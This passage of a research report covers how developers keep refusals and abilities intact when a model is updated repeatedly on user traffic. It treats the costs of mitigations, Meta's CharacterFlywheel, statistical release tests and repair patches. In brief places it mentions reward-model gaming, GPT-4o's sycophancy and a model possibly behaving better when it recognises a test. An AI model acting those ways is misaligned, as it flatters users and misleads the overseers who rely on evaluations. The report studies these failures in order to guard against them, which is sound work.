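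The safety score is meant to prevent a model from doing well by refusing everything:

S = correct refusals of harmful requests − γ · over-refusals of harmless requests

With γ = 1, a model that refuses every request scores zero. In the sequence that began with safety training, the final model's refusal rates of 81.2% on harmful requests and 11.7% on harmless ones would give a score of 69.5. But Shihab and colleagues report 85.3 for that sequence, and no positive γ can produce a score above 81.2. They do not give the value of γ, so the separate refusal rates are safer to rely on. The safety term seems to matter, since removing it from the reward lowered the average score from 85.8 to 78.4, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

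The method would be harder to use on user traffic. The controller's 200 practice runs include the future tasks, even though it has no access to them when it chooses a mixture. A developer cannot do practice runs on next month's traffic. Shihab and colleagues also found that the small model was a poorer guide in medicine and law, because it lacked enough knowledge of those fields. The tested controller came from a model about 20 times smaller than Llama. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would require a small model with about 50 billion parameters.

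### What each method costs

The estimates below are for updating all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number. The adapter row assumes adapters with 4.19 million parameters, like the private ones in the LINEUP comparison.

| Method | Extra memory or storage | Extra computation per step | Old data | Task labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, 25% replay | under 1 MB for 500 answers | 33% per new example | yes | no |
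| DER with stored logits | 25.6 GB for 500 answers | same as ER | yes | no |
| EWC | 32 GB | very little | only to compute importances | no, with a fixed reference model |
| KL penalty on current traffic | 16 GB | about 33% | no | no |
| A-GEM | 16 GB | up to 100% | yes | no |
| One adapter per task | 8 MB per adapter | very little | usually no | usually, during training |

EWC's two extra numbers per weight occupy 32 gigabytes, and estimating the Fisher importances requires a separate gradient for each safety example before training starts. The KL penalty requires a second copy of the model to supply the reference probabilities. Running that copy takes about a third as much computation as a training step because it involves no gradients. A-GEM stores a second gradient and doubles the computation if the safety batch is as large as the task batch. SafeAnchor's projection, which applies only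 to adapter weights, slowed each step by 17.8%.

A developer could shrink DER's 25.6 gigabytes by storing only the 100 highest scores at each position. With two bytes for each score and four to identify its token, 500 answers of 200 tokens take up 60 megabytes, about 430 times less. But the loss then no longer constrains the scores of the tokens left out.

Replay increases computation only if the developer keeps the amount of new data the same. If old examples fill a share p of each batch, training on all the new data takes 1/(1 − p) times as many steps, which is 1.33 times at 25% and 2 times at 50%. If old examples replace some of the new ones instead, the computation stays the same. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), a run with 5% replay used 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones instead of 100 billion new ones.

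The ranking of mitigations by memory use changes with model size. For a trillion-parameter model, EWC would need 4 terabytes and a reference model 2 terabytes, while DER's logits would still take 25.6 gigabytes, because their size depends on the vocabulary. Training an adapter avoids most of the extra memory, because EWC then needs importances only for the adapter's weights, and the developer can get the reference model's outputs by switching the adapter off.

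### What companies have disclosed

Meta has published one of the most detailed accounts of repeated training on user traffic. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company combined several of the methods above:

- It filtered traffic for safety and privacy, and limited each character to 3% of the conversations.
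- It mixed in safety examples and the data that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1.
- It used DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style.
- It then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which compared the model with an average of earlier checkpoints.
- It released a version only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

Reusing old training data did not fully protect the model's other abilities. The seventh version, the last before public launch, scored 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary Llama model. On a test of short Python programs, it scored 66.6% against the Llama model's 86.0%. Internal testers supplied much of the data up to that point, so these losses do not measure the damage from public traffic.

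False refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions, with temporary rises along the way. This helps users, but false refusals also fall when a model loses its safety training. The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list and Cursor's A/B results both omit compliance with harmful requests, so neither company's figures show whether the attack success rate rose from one version to the next.

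Fifteen versions is also a short series. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, it would take just over three days. Meta's supervised training appears to start from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint each time, which would stop errors from accumulating in the weights. Even so, engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test of the twelfth version, although a reward model trained on user traffic had scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned what scores well with the reward model instead of what people like.

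Other companies have described how they repair forgetting between training stages before release. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a second subject typically makes a model worse at the first, and that training on the first can make the second harder to learn. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that ordering the stages carefully reduces forgetting, but that abilities still drift as the number of training environments grows.

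The common remedy is on-policy distillation from a developer's own earlier checkpoints. Z.ai uses the final checkpoint of each earlier training stage as a teacher on prompts from that stage, according to *GLM-5* (2026). The current model writes an answer, and the gap between the teacher's probabilities and its own replaces the advantage in the reinforcement learning loss. One answer per prompt is enough, because the method does not compare answers within a group. Nvidia instead uses the checkpoint that scored best in each benchmark category as the teacher. DeepSeek-V4 also learns from several teachers and matches their probabilities over the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

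A developer could apply the same technique to live updates by using the reference model as the teacher on stored harmful and harmless requests. This would be an on-policy version of DER and should preserve refusals for similar reasons. But the technique's stated purpose in these reports is to recover skills, so they are weak evidence about safety.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that training a model towards its previous version raised average scores over successive stages of logic, mathematics, code and instruction-following. But part of the apparent improvement on logic came from a change of answer format. After the first stage, the model put its answers in tags that the scoring for two of the benchmarks did not recognise. When the researchers counted the answers in those tags, the model's score on one of these benchmarks rose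 from 54.1 to 61.2.

### Gaps in the research

In October 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss continual learning in large pretrained models. Their report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), identifies four needs that apply directly to training on user traffic.

The researchers called for evaluation methods that need less computation, because testing a model thoroughly can take more than fine-tuning it. They suggested smaller test sets that still cover many abilities, and methods that infer forgetting from changes in the weights or activations. They also called for systematic studies across model sizes to establish when size alone prevents forgetting. Few large comparisons of methods exist, and current benchmarks use artificial sequences of tasks. Kanan and colleagues propose benchmarks based on real uses, such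 as personalization over time, with realistic limits on computation.

A suitable benchmark for user traffic would divide a long stream of mixed conversations, some of them harmful or wrong, into dozens of updates. Researchers would run each method on models of several sizes and measure the attack success rate, over-refusal and ordinary abilities after every update. Among the methods compared here, SafeAnchor had the longest safety test, with five updates, and its safety score was still falling at the end.

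## Testing each update before release

None of these protections prevents every loss, so a developer has to test each update before releasing it. The developer compares the updated version, or candidate, with the reference model and blocks the release if the candidate is worse by more than a set amount.

### A release procedure

1. Save the reference model's exact weights and its answers to the test prompts.
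2. Set a limit for each behaviour before looking at any results.
3. Run the candidate on the same prompts and score both sets of answers with the same judge.
4. Reject the candidate if it breaks any limit.
5. Give an accepted candidate to a small share of users and monitor it.
6. Release it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, return those users to the previous version.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend a similar procedure. If a candidate fails, the developer keeps the old model and does not adjust the candidate and retest it on the same data. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes training a 4-billion-parameter model through a series of releases, adds the rule that a check nobody ran counts as failed. This rule helps only if the list of checks is complete, and OpenAI's list did not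 include sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The developer should test harmful compliance, over-refusal, sycophancy and capability separately, because an average can hide a serious decline in one of them. For example, a candidate model could have a lower average error than the reference model but exceed the limit for sycophancy.

| Fault | Reference model | Limit | Candidate |
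|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Tasks failed | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| Average | 11.25% | none | 11% |

In a preliminary run reported in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning clearly changed two of the seven kinds of misalignment tested, but the overall score did not move. Kaplan also explains that the judge should stay the same because mistakes it makes on both versions of the model mostly cancel out in the comparison.

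### Limits relative to the reference model

Suppose a test allows each update to lose up to 1% of the previous version's safety score. After 30 updates, the score could fall to 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the original, although every update passed. At one update every five hours, this would take about six days. If each update instead had to keep at least 95% of the reference model's score, the same losses would make the sixth update fail, after 30 hours.

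Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the decline that occurs when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this decline for diagnostic software. Each proposed version was slightly worse at either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients, and improved by half as much at the other. When the approval policy compared each version only with the last approved one, the software ended up significantly worse at both.

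If an update is compared only with the first version, it can lose all the improvement made since then and still pass. In the simulations, requiring each version to be acceptable relative to every approved version controlled bio-creep without blocking many good updates. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints could approximate this by comparing each update with just the reference model and the best version so far.

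### The number of test prompts

A small test cannot enforce a tight limit. With 240 prompts and a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way. Telling 5% from 6% takes far more prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

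This assumes that the two versions' results are independent, which is not true if both versions answer the same prompts. A paired test takes advantage of this dependence. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the outcome changed between versions.

Suppose the reference model fulfils 12 of 240 harmful requests and the candidate fulfils 20, including nine that the reference model refused. The candidate also refuses one that the reference model fulfilled. If the update had made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and nine or more would go in the harmful direction only 1.1% of the time. An unpaired comparison of the totals gives a probability of about 7%, which most researchers would not treat as significant.

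The number of prompts a paired test needs is proportional to the share whose outcome changes. If 3% change, about 2,350 prompts are enough to detect a one-point rise, compared with 8,150 for independent samples. Some changes are noise. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice, 1.3% of its scores changed, and up to 2.8% changed when the hardware or software differed. A developer should therefore first compare the reference model with itself to measure this noise. Despite the noise, the paired test could detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy with about 20,000 questions.

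Rewording the same questions adds less information than writing new ones. If 240 prompts are six versions each of 40 questions, and the model's result is the same on all six versions of a question, the margin of error is 6.8 points, compared with 2.8 for 240 separate questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for groups of related prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates how many test items a comparison needs, including when the same items are hard for both models.

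### What counts as a pass

Some release tests block an update only if they find clear evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it passes an update only if there is clear evidence that any harm is within a set limit. Suppose the limit is a two-point rise in ASR, and the measured rise is one point with a standard error of one point. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.6 points. The first kind of test passes this update because the true rise may be below two points, but the non-inferiority test blocks it because the rise may also be above two.

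With fewer prompts, the range widens, which makes a test for clear harm easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a candidate was a tenth over the limit on one of 32 test sets, each with 512 examples. It passed a test for clear harm 99.7% of the time and a non-inferiority test 2.6% of the time. Such a small excess is especially hard to detect, but the result shows that finding no significant regression is weak evidence of safety. Jackson and colleagues do not explain which kind of test Cursor uses.

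The strict test also blocks good updates when it has too few examples. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit. The test rejected every candidate update, even in an experiment where further training had raised average accuracy.

Testing many candidates on the same prompts can also let one that should fail pass by luck. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly over the limit, at least one passed a test with a 5% error rate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates reduced that share to 3.0%. A developer who repairs a failed update should therefore test the repaired version on new prompts.

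### Small losses over many updates

Frequent releases also give harmful updates many chances to pass by luck. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) divides one error allowance among all future updates. One suitable schedule gives the nth update a share proportional to 1/n². With a total allowance of 5% and an update every five hours, the first update gets 3% and the 34th, about a week later, gets 0.003%. The 34th test would need nearly four times as many prompts as a test with a 5% error rate.

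Pooling the results of several updates makes slow drift easier to detect. If the developer tests each update on 240 new prompts, a week's 34 updates provide 8,160 results, about enough to distinguish an average ASR of 6% from the reference model's 5%. But the developer must wait a week for that many results, and if ASR is rising, the average understates the latest version's ASR. For example, if ASR rises steadily from 5% to 7% over the week, the average is 6%.

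The developer can also pool different test sets. Kübler and colleagues found that this works best when a drop in performance is spread across many of them. If performance drops on only one test set, it is better to look at the largest drop.

Balachandran reduces the work of checking answers by having people label only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. Among harmless updates, 56% passed without any labels, because the models disagreed so rarely that the update could not have done much damage. When labels were necessary, a typical check took 327 labels instead of 2,906. These experiments used classifiers, and the method's guarantees do not cover open-ended answers scored by a judge. A developer could still ask people to read the answers where the judge's verdict changed. *RADE* (2026) similarly recommends inspecting requests whose outcome changes, such as from a refusal to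 an answer, but warns that this misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same.

### Release to a small share of users

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends testing updates on real traffic before a full release. In a shadow release, the updated model answers copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This protects users but doesn't show how they would react to the update. A canary release tests their reactions by giving the updated model to a small share of users. If a monitored measure crosses its limit, the system automatically returns them to the old version.

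Small releases can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300,000 conversations. Some faults also take time to notice. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after it had reached all users, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice such problems. A developer could train every five hours but release to everyone once a day, though the model would then learn from slightly older answers. The survey suggests stricter checks for systems that can use high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read information.

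### How tests go stale

A test becomes less useful when the model trains on material that resembles it. Users sometimes paste published benchmark questions into a chatbot, so unfiltered traffic can contain the test itself. The developer can search the training data for exact copies, but reworded ones are harder to find. *RADE* recommends using both a permanent test set and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. If the candidate matches the reference model on the permanent set but does worse on the fresh one, the permanent set may no longer be a reliable test.

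The test can also miss new behaviours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends adding past incidents to the permanent test set, which helps prevent the same failures from recurring but does not cover new ones.

Removing prompts to save time can also leave gaps in a test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Leaving these out nearly halved the test, but in one comparison it also removed 14% of the questions whose scores did change. In safety tests, dropping prompts that the model always refuses is risky because developers most need to preserve those refusals.

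Tests can also miss a change if they use only one reasoning setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to the safety questions were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the model became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Developers should therefore test every reasoning setting that users can choose, including no reasoning.

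A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Kaplan found no sign of this but could not rule it out. The model's behavior changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

### Evaluating a model that keeps learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning undermines evaluation. An evaluation describes the model as it was when tested, so if the weights keep changing during use, the results soon describe an outdated version.

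The article gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some security questions. Users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses fewer of these questions, although nobody has attacked it. Constant testing may not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests.

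The argument is strongest for models that learn during conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that when developers update a model in separate steps, an evaluation stays valid until the next update. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies would keep their most freely learning models mostly internal and release snapshots as fast as they could test them. Cursor already updates its model in batches, so each checkpoint is a fixed model that the company can test before release.

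Testing each update before release works well for batch updates if there is enough time to test. Automated tests can fit into a five-hour update cycle, but by the time a three-week outside evaluation finished, the model it tested would be about 100 versions old. Testing before release also doesn't protect a personal adapter that changes after every conversation, unless the developer holds back each change until it passes a test.

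Outside evaluations could remain valid for longer if a new one were required only when the model had moved a set distance from the evaluated version. The essay similarly distinguishes bounded updates, which keep a model near its tested checkpoint, from unbounded ones. The limits on harmful compliance, over-refusal, sycophancy and capability could serve as the bound. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that no mature theory exists of how much drift is safe. It also hopes that developers will be able to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusal after every update, but the refusal direction has so far predicted behaviour poorly.

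### Repairing a failed update

Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest repair, provided the developer has kept its weights. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* rolls back to the release the current one was trained from, which works after a sudden failure. After a slow decline, that release may be almost as bad, so the developer should return to the latest version that is within the limits set relative to the reference model. Rollback also discards whatever the model learned from the update, and the fault may return if the next update uses the same data.

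*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, groups the alternatives by what they require. Correcting the finished weights requires earlier checkpoints for comparison and takes seconds. Repeating the update with a safety constraint requires the training data and takes hours. Unlearning requires examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

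Another option is a short replay run, like the one SafeAnchor triggers when refusals fall. However, training on written refusals can make a model refuse too much.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prepare a repair in advance. They train a LoRA adapter, called a safety patch, by alternating two steps:

1. Switch the patch off and train the model on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks, which gradually damages its safety.
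2. Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones.

The patch therefore learns to repair many degrees of damage. The developer can add it to any version fine-tuned from the same original model. Training the patch took about 21 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, and adding it to an updated model took less than half a second.

Li and colleagues tested the patch on models trained on a mixture of harmful examples and one ordinary task. The table gives the results for Llama. Safety is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. SafeDelta also corrects the finished weights, while OneShot briefly retrains the model on a safety example.

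| Repair | Summaries: safety | Summaries: task score | Database queries: safety | Database queries: task score | Mathematics: safety | Mathematics: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 47 | 20 | 76 | 12 | 40 |
| Safe LoRA | 83 | 8 | 93 | 49 | 92 | 33 |
| SafeDelta | 98 | 37 | 98 | 69 | 98 | 2 |
| OneShot | 47 | 47 | 35 | 75 | 33 | 40 |
| TRACE | 100 | 47 | 98 | 77 | 100 | 40 |

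TRACE was the only repair that restored safety without a large loss on at least one task. On Qwen3.5-9B, it gave safety rates of 94 to 100% and changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. Training on gradually damaged models was essential. A patch trained only on the undamaged model gave a safety rate of 16%, and one trained only on the most damaged version gave 9%, about the same as no repair.

The main doubt is whether the patch makes a model refuse harmless requests, a question Li and colleagues left for future work. They trained the patch to make the model give the same one-sentence refusal to every harmful request, which carries the same risk as replaying written refusals. The patch preserved general knowledge and task scores, but those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also tested only two models, of about eight or nine billion parameters, and neither had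 gone through a long series of updates. A developer should run the full release test on a patched model before using it.

### Rules for updated models

Regulators of medical software faced the problem of frequent updates before most developers of language models did. In 2019, according to Feng and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. It then proposed approving a company's plan in advance. The plan would describe the changes the company expected to make and how it would check them, and the company could release updates that followed the plan without another review. The proposal did not specify the tests, and Feng and colleagues designed their approval policies to fill that gap.

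A similar arrangement could suit language models. An outside body would approve the reference model, the tests and the limits rather than each checkpoint, because it could not review a new one every five hours. It would also need to inspect the results regularly and replace outdated tests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current AI rules concentrate on the period before release. The EU's AI Act also applies after release to systems it classes as high-risk. Balachandran notes that Article 72 covers monitoring after release, in proportion to the risk, and Article 12 covers record-keeping. A developer can prepare for such duties by recording the parent version, the training data and settings, and the full test results for every update, as *The Frontier Must Grow* does.
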